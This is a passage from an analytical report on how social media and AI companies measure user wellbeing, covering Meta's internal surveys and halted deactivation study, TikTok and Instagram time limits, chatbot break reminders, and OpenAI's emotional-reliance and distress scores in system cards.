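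Some of Meta's staff concluded that no wellbeing improvement could meet the company's standard. In a message that the school districts quote, one complained that it was "too high to be achievable". The districts also cite a rule that allowed changes to the ranking algorithm to worsen a safety measure by 0.1% for users in general and by 0.24% for teenagers.

Meta's own expert witness conceded that the looser limit for teenagers might protect them less than it should. The looser limit could have an innocent explanation, because smaller groups give noisier measurements and a strict limit would block many harmless changes by chance. Noise shrinks with the square root of a group's size, and another document in the brief puts teenagers at 18% of daily users. A measurement for 18% of users would be about 2.4 times as noisy as one for all users, which matches the ratio between the two limits. Even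 if Meta set the limits this way, the rule still allowed teenagers more than twice as much harm per launch. A company could instead reduce the noise by collecting more data on teenagers.

### Béjar's survey of bad experiences

Arturo Béjar told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) that he led Facebook's work on keeping users safe and supported from 2009 to 2015. He later returned as a consultant. Meta had a measure of content that broke its rules, but this missed harmful content that broke no rule, such as a comment that humiliates a fourteen-year-old. In June and July 2021, Instagram surveyed its users about what had happened to them. According to slides that surfaced in a court case (Instagram, 2024), the survey was meant to give a consistent picture of bad experiences so that the company could track its progress every half-year.

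Claims Journal (2026) reports that nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images on Instagram. About 8% in that age group had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. In testimony quoted by Rappler, Béjar said 13% of 13-to-15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week, a figure researchers reached after a revision. In a letter to Zuckerberg that Vote Smart reproduces, senators said more than half of Instagram users reported at least one bad experience a week.

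The school districts contrast Meta's public reports with what appears to be the same survey, which had nearly 250,000 respondents. In the survey, 6.7% of people had seen suicide or self-harm content in the past week. Meta publicly estimated that such content made up at most 0.05% of what people viewed. The districts call the public figure misleading. KSL's *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress* reports that Béjar accused the company of presenting "carefully crafted metrics".

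Both figures could be accurate. If one view in 2,000 contains self-harm and those views are spread evenly, someone who views n posts in a week has a 1 − 0.9995ⁿ chance of seeing at least one such post. That chance reaches 6.7% at about 140 posts, which many people scroll through in a single evening. The public figure could still mislead because it is a share of all views, including an enormous number of harmless ones. A parent who reads "0.05%" will probably not guess that it could mean one child in fifteen sees self-harm content every week.

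In the autumn of 2021, Béjar took the results to Zuckerberg and other senior executives. He told senators that his appeals produced no results. There is no public evidence that the company blocked or changed a launch because of the survey.

Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, said in a 2025 deposition that the company generally doesn't share survey results and that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". Stone similarly said that the nudity figure came from asking users rather than reviewing posts, Shepparton News reports. Self-reports can be unreliable, as the revised figure on sexual advances shows. But Instagram built the survey to track change, and if teenagers exaggerate by about the same amount each time, a fall between rounds still indicates an improvement. The trend can therefore be useful even though the 13% figure calls for caution.

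### The halted deactivation study

Surveys like Béjar's can't show whether a platform causes unhappiness, because unhappy people may use it more. In late 2019 Meta designed an experiment called Project Mercury to find out. With the research firm Nielsen, it would ask a random group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, then use surveys and phone data to compare them with people who hadn't stopped. The researchers thought their design was much better than those outside academics had used.

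According to documents in the school districts' brief, people in a Meta pilot study who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project, saying that press coverage had biased the participants, because people who had read that Facebook was bad for them would expect to feel better without it. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked whether that could really explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that if the results leaked, Meta would look like a tobacco company that had known cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet.

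The districts allege that Meta buried proof of harm. Stone, quoted in Legal Reader, says that the pilot was run to test whether the design could overcome people's expectations, and that the study stopped because it couldn't.

Stone's objection is serious, since nobody can give people a placebo Facebook. But that was just as true when Meta commissioned the study, and the company could have published the pilot with a warning. The districts also say Meta lied to the Senate in December 2020 by answering "No" when asked whether it could determine if increased use was correlated with signs of depression in teenage girls. The pilot alone doesn't prove that Meta lied, because the brief describes it as covering Facebook users in general, but withholding it left senators with less information than Meta had.

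Even a perfectly run Mercury study might have found only a modest effect. In large randomized experiments before the 2020 US election, people who stayed off Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who stayed off for one week. For Instagram, the difference was about 0.04. If five more weeks without the entire product improve wellbeing that little on average, a single ranking change will usually have a far smaller effect, too small for an ordinary A/B test to detect. The average may also hide people who were much worse off.

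### Where user-centred measures held

YouTube has used surveys in ranking for years. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive there, described the system in a 2021 post on the company's blog. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never see a survey, so YouTube trains a model on the responses to predict how everyone else would have answered, and uses the predictions in its recommendations. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as common. Platforms ask some users whether an item was worth their time, or whether they are seeing too much clickbait, and use a model to predict the answers for all users.

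YouTube also has a history of accepting short-term losses. Goodrow wrote that views immediately fell by 20% when it began to rank by watch time instead of clicks. Its later decision to demote trashy videos also reduced watch time at first. But both changes helped engagement in the long run, and a satisfaction rating isn't quite a wellbeing metric, because someone can honestly give a video five stars at three in the morning and still regret the night as a whole.

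The 2022 Facebook post *Notifications: why less is more* describes an experiment in which the company sent a group of people far fewer notifications, keeping the ones that seemed most worthwhile. Visits dropped at first, and a team that judged the change after two weeks would have rejected it. Visits then recovered over the following months. After about a year, the group was using Facebook more than people who still got every notification, and was more satisfied.

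Giving up notifications is hard for a company that needs visits in the short term. The school districts cite a Meta document in which half of Facebook's daily Android users and a third of its daily iPhone users opened the app by tapping a notification. In another Meta document, an employee describes a "very clear and strong message" from Zuckerberg that the number of daily users was a bigger concern at that point than user experience.

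The 2024 review by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that such cases are part of a wider pattern. It found strong evidence that ranking by engagement raises retention, and that platforms can raise it further by adding quality signals and asking users about individual posts. Ranking changes could also alter how often people reported specific bad experiences, such as harassment, though effects on overall wellbeing were usually too small to measure. This supports using narrow questions like Béjar's, which ask about experiences in the past week rather than life in general.

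A quality signal that improves retention will pass a launch review whether or not anyone cares about wellbeing. So a list of successful non-engagement signals is good evidence that wellbeing and engagement often align, but weak evidence of what companies do when they conflict.

Less engagement is not always better for users. El Malki and colleagues cite Meta experiments from 2020 in which feeds closer to chronological order cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, far more than the 0.29% loss from hiding likes. The school districts quote Meta research in which teenagers complained bitterly that Instagram's feed wasn't chronological. But in a document that Gizmodo published, a Facebook employee called the evidence in favour of ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", while arguing that ranked feeds also had drawbacks for the experience as a whole. Ranking probably gives people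 more of what they enjoy, but also more content than they want. A company that refuses to offer a chronological feed may be protecting its revenue, or it may have correctly predicted how its users would respond to one.

### The four tests

Companies sometimes passed the first test by making decisions for users' sake that reduced engagement. The clearest case is Facebook's loss of 50 million hours of use a day. But Zuckerberg said he expected the shift towards friends and family to be good for the business in the long run, and YouTube's sacrifices also benefited its business in the long run. None of these cases involves a company knowingly accepting a permanent loss. Hiding like counts came closest to requiring one, but Instagram launched the feature in a form that caused almost no loss.

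Definitions were not very stable. Facebook repeatedly changed the MSI weights, sometimes for good reasons, and it also changed its measure of "problematic use". In 2018, after a survey of 20,000 Americans, staff put severe problematic use at 3.1% and mild at 55%. In 2019 they rewrote the questions to resemble standard mental health scales, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries, and got 12.5%. To count, people had to report, at least "very often", both a loss of control or guilt and harm to their sleep, relationships, parenting or productivity. The two results aren't comparable, but the change made the company look worse, so it was hardly self-serving.

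According to the school districts, Meta released the 3.1% figure as an upper bound and never disclosed the 12.5%. It did not disclose the Mercury pilot either, but its analysts wrote publicly about the notification experiment, which benefited both users and the company. Even if each published result is sound, a reader would get far too favorable a picture. When Haugen's leak made some of the unflattering research public in 2021, Meta released annotated versions that played it down. One of the researchers said in a message, which the districts quote, that the company was "absolutely throwing us under the bus."

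Outsiders could check almost nothing in time to affect the companies' decisions. The Harvard researchers could examine the decision on hidden likes only because someone had leaked the test results, and when they wrote about it in 2023, hiding likes had already been optional for more than two years.

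## Whether time limits and break reminders changed use

Users can see time limits and break reminders, unlike ranking formulas or launch reviews. These tools should also be the easiest part of a company's wellbeing work to evaluate, because the company already logs how long people stay and doesn't need a noisy survey to learn whether a reminder made them leave.

### TikTok's 60-minute default

In March 2023 TikTok announced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for every user under 18. *TikTok is installing a 1-hour time limit for children and teens* (Chapman, 2023) explains that teenagers who reach the limit have to enter a passcode, making what TikTok calls an "active decision" to keep watching. For a child under 13, a parent has to set or enter the passcode, which allows only another 30 minutes. Teenagers can also opt out of the default, and TikTok then prompts them to choose their own limit.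 For users aged 13 to 17, the limit is therefore a reminder that they can dismiss with a passcode.

TikTok had tested its time-limit tool and knew roughly how much it would reduce use. Teenagers averaged about 108.5 minutes a day without the tool and 107 minutes with it. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports these figures from a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general. The attorney general's office had redacted them so poorly that Kentucky Public Radio could copy and paste the hidden text. A judge then sealed the whole complaint.

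The tool cut average use by 1.5 minutes, or 1.4%. If every teenager had stopped at 60 minutes, the average would have been at most 60, so the prompt achieved at most about 3% of the reduction that an enforced limit would have. The result would be the same if one typical teenager in 32 obeyed the limit and the rest entered the passcode to keep going. Allyn and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error, so the reduction might be due to chance.

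A 1.4% fall in time spent means little to a teenager, but a product team would notice it. It is nearly five times the 0.29% fall from hiding like counts on Instagram. TikTok released a tool that its own tests suggested would reduce viewing somewhat, which counts slightly in its favour.

According to the documents, TikTok measured the tool's success by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee said the goal was to contribute to daily active users and retention. People who feel in control of an app may keep it for longer, so a reminder can meet that goal without reducing anyone's daily use. An executive said that TikTok's "break" videos, which urge people to stop scrolling, were a useful talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective". The complaint alleges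 that TikTok never revisited the 60-minute tool's small effect.

TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He said the company had introduced default screen-time limits voluntarily, and he criticised NPR, where Allyn and colleagues work, for publishing sealed material. His point about context has some force, because Kentucky chose the quotations to win a case. In a follow-up, *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024), the same reporters also attribute the remarks about public trust and time spent to a single project manager, who may not have spoken for the company. But in the statement NPR quoted, Haurek didn't dispute the test result, and TikTok could settle the matter by publishing the test and what it did in response.

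Revealing Reality's *Infinite Scroll* found that the children it studied averaged 1 hour 41 minutes a day on TikTok, well past the default one-hour limit. The researchers captured use directly from the children's devices, which is better than asking them, but the sample was only 21 children in the UK, according to the 5Rights Foundation's summary. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the children would have watched without the limit.

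### Instagram's reminders and Teen Accounts

Instagram announced its Take a Break feature in December 2021, the day before its head, Adam Mosseri, testified to Congress about social media and young people. Users who turned it on got a message after a set time suggesting that they pause. Mosseri wrote in a blog post that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that state lawyers at an August 2026 trial produced an internal document that put the share of teenagers using the feature at 1.8%.

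The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less* points out that both figures can be right, because one describes only the people who had turned the feature on. If an app offers a tool to 100,000 teenagers, 2,000 turn it on and 1,800 of them keep it on, the company can truthfully advertise a 90% retention rate. Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed the low uptake.

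Android Authority's *Apps may keep giving us tools to break our addiction to them* (2026) reports an even lower estimate from a former Meta data scientist, who said that between 0.165% and 0.2% of teenagers properly used Take a Break. Meta's lawyers replied that this was still hundreds of thousands of people. An optional tool can be worth building for a minority who want it, but none of these percentages shows whether that minority then spent less time on Instagram.

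Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, reached 8.7% of teenagers, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's safety features in 2022 and 2023, testified that Meta's leadership did not approve turning it on by default for younger teenagers. He said making the safety features default would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement. Meta settled before the jury could consider his testimony, but if he is right, his forecast is good evidence that the defaults would have worked, because a reminder that everyone ignores would not reduce engagement.

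In late 2024, after states had sued it, Meta changed the defaults and began moving teenagers into Teen Accounts. These accounts mute notifications from 10 pm to 7 am and tell teenagers to leave the app after 60 minutes in a day. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to change either setting. Mosseri testified that by then the low uptake of Take a Break was "entirely moot". Uptake doesn't show whether a tool works when everyone has it. A more useful figure would be how many people leave the app when they see the message. Ortutay (2026) notes in *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* that a teenager who doesn't want a break can swipe the message away.

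Outside researchers have tested whether the tools work at all. For Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), Arturo Béjar and researchers from Cybersecurity for Democracy used test accounts to try features Meta had announced. Fairplay campaigns for tighter regulation and Béjar later testified against Meta, but other people could repeat their tests. The testers gave a failing grade to five of seven announcements about time spent. Users could snooze the 60-minute reminder for the rest of the day. The testers never managed to trigger the "nighttime nudge", which Fortune (2024) had described as a black screen that would appear after ten minutes of use past 10 pm and that teenagers could not turn off. Quiet Mode generally worked.

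Fairplay also could not find Take a Break and concluded that Meta had discontinued it, but Mosseri later testified that it was on by default. Perhaps he meant the 60-minute reminder, which does much the same thing.

Value the Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises* includes Meta's response that teenagers in the new accounts spent less time on Instagram at night. This is the right kind of claim, but it needs a number and a comparison group.

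A broader audit in 2026 had similar results. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* describes tests of 86 features on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Only 35 worked as the companies had promised and were easy enough for a child to find. One in three tools against compulsive use, such as time limits and break reminders, passed. TikTok replied that its internal review had found its features working as intended. Audits like these can establish whether a reminder appears, but because they use test accounts, they can't show how real teenagers respond to it.

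Parental controls may not help much either. ContentGrip's *Meta’s internal study suggests parental controls don’t curb teen social media overuse* describes a survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents that Meta ran with the University of Chicago. The survey found no measurable effect of parental supervision, including time limits, on compulsive use. This is weak evidence because parents are more likely to set limits for children who already overuse an app, which could hide a real benefit in survey data.

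### Defaults, friction and dismissal

The average time that a reminder saves is roughly

r × c × m

where r is the share of users who see it on a given day, c is the share of those who stop, and m is the number of minutes that stopping saves them.

Suppose each teenager who stops when reminded uses the app for 30 minutes less that day. If 1.8% of teenagers have turned the reminder on, all of them see it every day and half of them stop, average use across all teenagers falls by 16 seconds a day. If the company turns the reminder on by default, and 60% of teenagers see it but only 5% of those stop because most never asked for it, average use falls by 54 seconds. If the same 60% can't dismiss the reminder and so all stop, it falls by 18 minutes.

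These figures are invented, but they show why a default can reach almost everyone and still achieve very little. Swiping a message away takes less effort than closing the app, and the message arrives in the middle of a feed, when users are likely to be acting on impulse, according to Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model. An internal TikTok document similarly stated that minors "do not have executive function to control their screen time".

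People spend less time on social media when they can set limits in advance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that tracked their phone use. A random group could also use it to set daily limits on other apps. Over twelve weeks, that group spent about 22 minutes a day less on social media and similar apps, a fall of 16%. The participants were adults who had volunteered for a study, so the effect on teenagers could be quite different. Because the app tracked everyone's use, the experiment isolates the effect of the limits and offers no support for a screen-time dashboard that only displays statistics.

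Changes inside an app can work too. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) followed 58 university students for six weeks and changed how Facebook worked for them in the middle two. Students who saw reminders of their own goals spent less time on the site and visited it less often, and they still visited less often after the reminders were removed. Removing the news feed made visits shorter. The study was small, and its participants were fairly light users who typically spent about 21 minutes a day on Facebook in the browser. But *Can't Stop* (2026), a review of earlier research, also finds that interventions built into an app work better against infinite scrolling than external ones such as usage timers. One such intervention adds a small obstacle to scrolling, giving the user a moment to think before each new post.

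Meta may soon have to use much stronger measures under a settlement it agreed to with US states in August 2026, subject to a judge's approval. Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel announces landmark settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit for minors across Instagram and Facebook, plus compulsory breaks after 15 minutes of continuous use and at 60 and 90 minutes. Teenagers will need a parent's approval to lift the limit. The limit should reduce time spent on the features it covers, but it excludes messaging and long-form video, according to The Korea Times' *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026). Teenagers could watch longer videos instead or switch to another company's app, so the time that Meta counts could fall by more than their total screen time.

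### Reminders in ChatGPT and Claude

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT that appear automatically during long sessions. The company's published example reads, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither is clearly a way to stop, and a click on the second could mean that the user liked the conversation, liked the reminder, or wanted to close the box.

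When OpenAI announced the feature, it did not say how long a session must last before the reminder appears or give any figure for the reminder's effect on use. It promised to keep adjusting the reminders so that they "feel natural and helpful". That is a reasonable design aim, but it could lead the company towards reminders that users don't mind because they ignore them.

In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, announced a beta dashboard that summarises what a person has used Claude for over the past one to twelve months (*Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude*, 2026). It also includes questions about Claude's role in the user's life, such as which tasks they would want to keep for themselves even if Claude were faster. Users can set quiet hours or schedule break reminders, and they can dismiss both. Axios called the dashboard AI's "screen-time moment" (*Anthropic's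 Reflection*, 2026), although it didn't show time spent at launch. Anthropic said it would add this soon.

According to Anthropic's help page *See your monthly recap*, the dashboard is available to everyone on an eligible plan who has Claude's memory turned on, but Claude creates the summary only when the user opens the right page in settings. The summary covers mobile conversations, but people can't view it in the mobile app. If people respond as they did to Take a Break, very few will turn on the break reminders, and those who do will probably already think about their habits.

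The summary also plays down the use most relevant to emotional reliance, since it never leads with sensitive or distressing topics and never counts them. This is reasonable, since few people want to read what share of the month they spent talking about a divorce. But someone who turns to Claude for comfort every night could read the summary without learning how often they do so. They would see their busiest hour, their total number of conversations, and suggestions for using Claude more skilfully. Some of these, such as setting up a project, might well increase use.

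Like OpenAI, Anthropic did not report any effect on use when it announced its feature. Both companies describe these tools as ways to support people's own choices, a justification that is easier to defend for adults doing their work than for teenagers watching videos. A reminder may also work better in a chat than during a video, because it can appear before the user types the next message. But someone halfway through a tax return has a good reason to ignore it.

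### Telling a working tool from a publicity measure

A company can test a reminder fairly easily by keeping a holdout group without it for several months and comparing that group's total daily use with that of everyone who was meant to get it. Counting everyone avoids the problem with Instagram's 90% figure, which left out teenagers who had never turned the feature on. Measuring whole days matters because a person can close the app at the reminder and return ten minutes later.

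Such an experiment doesn't need to be large. If daily use has a standard deviation of 90 minutes between teenagers, the formula Chou uses at Netflix gives about 850 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% cut in TikTok's 108.5 minutes. Detecting a cut of 1.5 minutes would take about 44,000 in each group, which is still easy for an app with millions of young users. So a company with no result to show has probably chosen not to measure the effect, or not to publish what it found.

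Fairplay's list of questions for regulators includes several that Meta could answer from its logs, such as how many teenagers close the app when they see a reminder, how long they stay away, and how many snooze the reminder for the rest of the day. The answers would show where a reminder fails, but without a comparison group they wouldn't show how many people were about to leave anyway.

An optional reminder might help the few people who want one, even if its average effect is small. A company could test this by asking users whether they want to cut down, then offering the reminder to a random half of those who say yes. For an AI assistant, it would make sense to look separately at people with very long or very late sessions, and to ask them afterwards whether they had used it as they meant to, since time spent is a weak guide to wellbeing.

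The most revealing evidence is how a company responds to a disappointing test. A company that wants people to stop will try a version that is harder to dismiss, and accept lower engagement if it works. TikTok's test had clearly disappointed before the company launched its time limit, but according to Kentucky, TikTok measured the limit's success by press coverage.

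## How AI companies score emotional reliance and distress

Break reminders don't change an assistant's answers, but AI companies also try to change how their assistants talk to people who are lonely, attached to the assistant or in crisis, and they score the results. OpenAI has published such scores since October 2025, mostly in system cards, the documents a company releases with a model to describe its testing.

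### How OpenAI produces the score

OpenAI starts with what it calls a taxonomy, a detailed guide to good and bad replies in one kind of sensitive conversation. The taxonomy for emotional reliance separates healthy use from an exclusive attachment to the model that comes at the expense of someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI then has the model reply to more than 1,000 difficult conversations that show signs of such attachment. Another language model grades each reply against company policy, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The score, which OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that don't break the policy.

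That is a low bar, since a reply can be vague or useless without being unsafe. The October 2025 version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, scored 97.6% on emotional reliance in the addendum. In a blog post the same day, OpenAI made a stronger claim about what appears to be the same result, calling it 97% "compliant with our desired behavior".

OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly. This keeps the test difficult, and OpenAI warns that the failure rates don't represent ordinary use. It also inflates new models' scores relative to old ones. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of difficult conversations, but on different ones. If the test consists of the old model's failures, the old model scores close to zero and the new one close to 100%, although neither is safer. The score rose from 50.7% for the August version to 97.6% seven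 weeks later, and some of that increase may have come from this effect.

The company also uses its taxonomies to both train and grade the model, so the model may learn to sound caring without getting better at detecting which users need care.

Clinicians give OpenAI's scoring some protection from engagement incentives. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal replies, rated the models' replies or advised on the approach. But OpenAI recruited them, wrote the policy, chose the conversations and built the grader.

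### How much the October update improved ChatGPT

OpenAI's headline claim was that the update had cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%. This estimate came from real ChatGPT traffic. The company also had its automated test and the ratings of clinicians, who compared more than 1,800 replies from new and old models. The three methods gave quite different reductions in bad replies:

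| | Automated test | Real traffic | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 95% | 80% | 42% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |

The first two columns compare the October model with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. That should have made the clinicians' figures larger. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the October update then removed 65% of the remaining poor replies, the total reduction would be about 74%, but the clinicians found a reduction of 39%.

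Some of this gap may come from the choice of conversations, because the clinicians rated difficult ones and most real traffic is easier. But the automated test also used difficult conversations, and it showed the largest improvement for reliance and psychosis. The clinicians may have objected to replies that the written policy allows. Their figures still show a substantial improvement, and are probably the best guide to its size from a professional's point of view.

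Clinicians aren't a perfect standard either. If each reply has a right verdict and clinicians make independent mistakes, two of them agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², where a is the chance that one clinician is right. Their 71 to 77% agreement, mentioned earlier, then implies that each is right about 82 to 87% of the time. So a score of 97% measures agreement with OpenAI's rules, not how often the model gives the clinically correct reply, because clinicians can't identify the correct reply that reliably.

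### How many users show signs of distress

In the same post, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Its estimate for heightened attachment is also 0.15%. With 1.2 billion weekly users, these rates would mean 840,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

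Small detector errors can change these estimates a lot because the signs are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a detector flags 0.15% of users and catches 90% of those who are affected. If it also wrongly flags one unaffected user in 2,000, the true rate is about 0.11%. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, the true rate is about 0.06%. If it instead flags no unaffected users but misses half of the affected ones, the true rate is 0.30%. OpenAI didn't publish its detector's error rates, so readers can't tell which of these is closest.

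A small adjustment to the detector could therefore halve the published number without any change among users. A company could easily capture the metric this way, whether deliberately or by accident. Similarly, a rise from 0.15% to 0.20% might only reflect a more sensitive detector.

The weekly figure for suicidal planning counts only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who hint at it. The share of users affected over a year could range from 0.15%, if the same people show the signs every week, to 7.8%, if different people do each week. Attachment probably lasts longer than a crisis, so the identical weekly figures for attachment and suicidal planning could correspond to very different numbers of people over a year.

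### What happened to the scores afterwards

OpenAI promised to make emotional reliance and mental health part of its standard safety tests, and it did. It published the next scores two weeks later, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). ("Thinking" models reason at length before they answer, and "Instant" models usually don't.) The scores for ChatGPT's everyday models over the first few months were as follows, with November's rescoring of the older models in brackets:

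| Model | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 version | 50.7% (68.8%) | 27.3% (25.1%) |
| GPT-5, October 2025 version | 97.6% (98.6%) | 92.6% (94.4%) |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 94.5% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | 93.8% | 99.5% |

Between October and November, the August model's reliance score rose by 18 percentage points, although the model was already obsolete. Chance couldn't produce such a large change in a test with 1,000 conversations, so OpenAI had presumably altered the conversations or the grading. It had warned that the new tests might change.

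GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational than its predecessor, had a failure rate of 5.5% on emotional reliance, up from 1.4%, and 11.7% on mental health, up from 5.6%. OpenAI called these regressions slight. If the November test was about as large as October's, the reliance score fell by around five standard errors, far too much to be explained by noise. OpenAI launched the model, pointed out that it still beat the August version, and said it was investigating.

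OpenAI also measured replies to real users during the A/B test. GPT-5.1 Instant appeared to do worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance and slightly better on mental health, both with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly lower than its predecessor on emotional reliance in the prepared conversations but did better with real users, with high statistical confidence. So scores on the prepared conversations don't always predict whether a new model will do better or worse with real users. One reason may be that the prepared conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from older models, unlike most real conversations.

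The scores may have influenced what OpenAI worked on next. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Instant had nearly eliminated failures on the mental health test, and that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 95.5% on emotional reliance, up from 78.5%. OpenAI listed emotional reliance among the areas where both kinds of model had especially improved, but the Instant model's reliance score fell slightly.

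By July 2026, OpenAI had replaced both scores in its main safety table with a different test. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), another program simulates a troubled user and responds to what the model writes, so each conversation can develop differently. The new score is the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy, whereas the old one covered only the final reply. The new test is more realistic in one respect, because dependence and delusion often build up gradually. OpenAI also said that earlier tests had become too easy in some areas.

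The switch to scoring individual replies also makes the results look better than counting conversations with violations would. GPT-5.6 Sol, the new flagship, scored 95.3% on emotional reliance. If each reply had an independent 4.7% chance of breaking the policy, 62% of twenty-reply conversations would contain at least one violation. Violations probably cluster in the worst conversations, which would lower that share, but readers can't calculate the actual share from the published score.

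OpenAI ran several older models through the new test so that readers could compare them:

| Reasoning model | Emotional reliance | Mental health | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 85.7% | 75.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 95.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 82.0% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 99.1% | 85.6% |

This rescoring is good practice, and it meets about half of the second test, a stable definition. Readers can't follow the original score over time, because OpenAI says that results from older cards are generally not comparable. But the rescored results show a clear step backwards at GPT-5.5, which did worse on self-harm than any of the four earlier models. OpenAI published these figures without discussing them beside the table.

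The July card also includes a measure based on a sample of past ChatGPT conversations rather than hand-picked ones. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each conversation and labelled the results automatically. It forecast that replies breaking the mental health policy would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of the total. A rate that low is reassuring about a typical conversation, but OpenAI still needs difficult tests because a model could do much worse with people in crisis and hardly change the average.

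### A worse score and a launch

In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's free users a new default model and its paying users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that Sol had a 9.9% failure rate on the simulated self-harm conversations, triple the 3.3% rate of the everyday model it replaced. OpenAI acknowledged that the regression was statistically significant but still launched the model.

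OpenAI explained that an experiment with real users had shown no increase in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and said it would keep monitoring and look into why the two results differed. This argument is reasonable if the experiment was large, but OpenAI didn't report its size or margin of error, and had said of GPT-5.1 that such experiments give very uncertain results for rare problems. The model may have been just as safe, or the experiment may have been too imprecise to detect an increase.

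The decision resembles the one OpenAI made about the sycophantic update in April 2025, when it gave good results from a live test more weight than a warning from another source. But the live test in 2025 measured whether users liked the model, while the one in 2026 measured whether the replies were harmful. ChatGPT also has protections that the prepared tests leave out, such as passing sensitive conversations to safer models. The new model had advantages too, including about 60% fewer factual errors on difficult questions.

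The emotional reliance score also fell, from 98.9% to 96.1%, so failures more than tripled. OpenAI called the scores comparable because the change was not statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, a change of that size would be significant unless the test was equivalent to fewer than about 240 independent replies from each model. The actual number of replies may be much larger, because replies within a conversation are related. A test that can't reliably detect a tripling of failures is a weak guardrail, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

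The August card was also the first to include separate tests for users under 18. Sol scored higher than the previous model in five of the six categories, including eating disorders, where the score rose from 63.5% to 80.8%. In the sixth, emotional reliance, the score fell from 93.7% to 92.1%, again not a significant change.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and in all six categories for teenagers. The card seems to compare Astra with the July version of Sol, since the general health scores it lists for Sol match July's, not August's. The July version scored 85.6% on self-harm, so Astra could improve on it and still score well below GPT-5.4. The cheaper GPT-6 models released later that month performed about as well as the ones they replaced.

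### Whether any published threshold blocks a release

OpenAI doesn't publish a minimum score for emotional reliance or distress. In the GPT-5.2 card, it wrote that a model met its "safety launch requirements" on images related to self-harm, but it didn't say what the requirements were. Staff had first reviewed the model's failures by hand and attributed them to the grader. Other cards refer to a "safety bar", also without a number.

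OpenAI is more specific about biological weapons. Its system card for the GPT-6 models lists numerical thresholds beside the results. For example, on one test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the threshold for "High" capability is 31%, and GPT-6 Sol scored 50.6%. OpenAI can still launch a model that crosses such a threshold, but it has committed to adding extra safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still has separate sections for the tests behind each level of biological risk.

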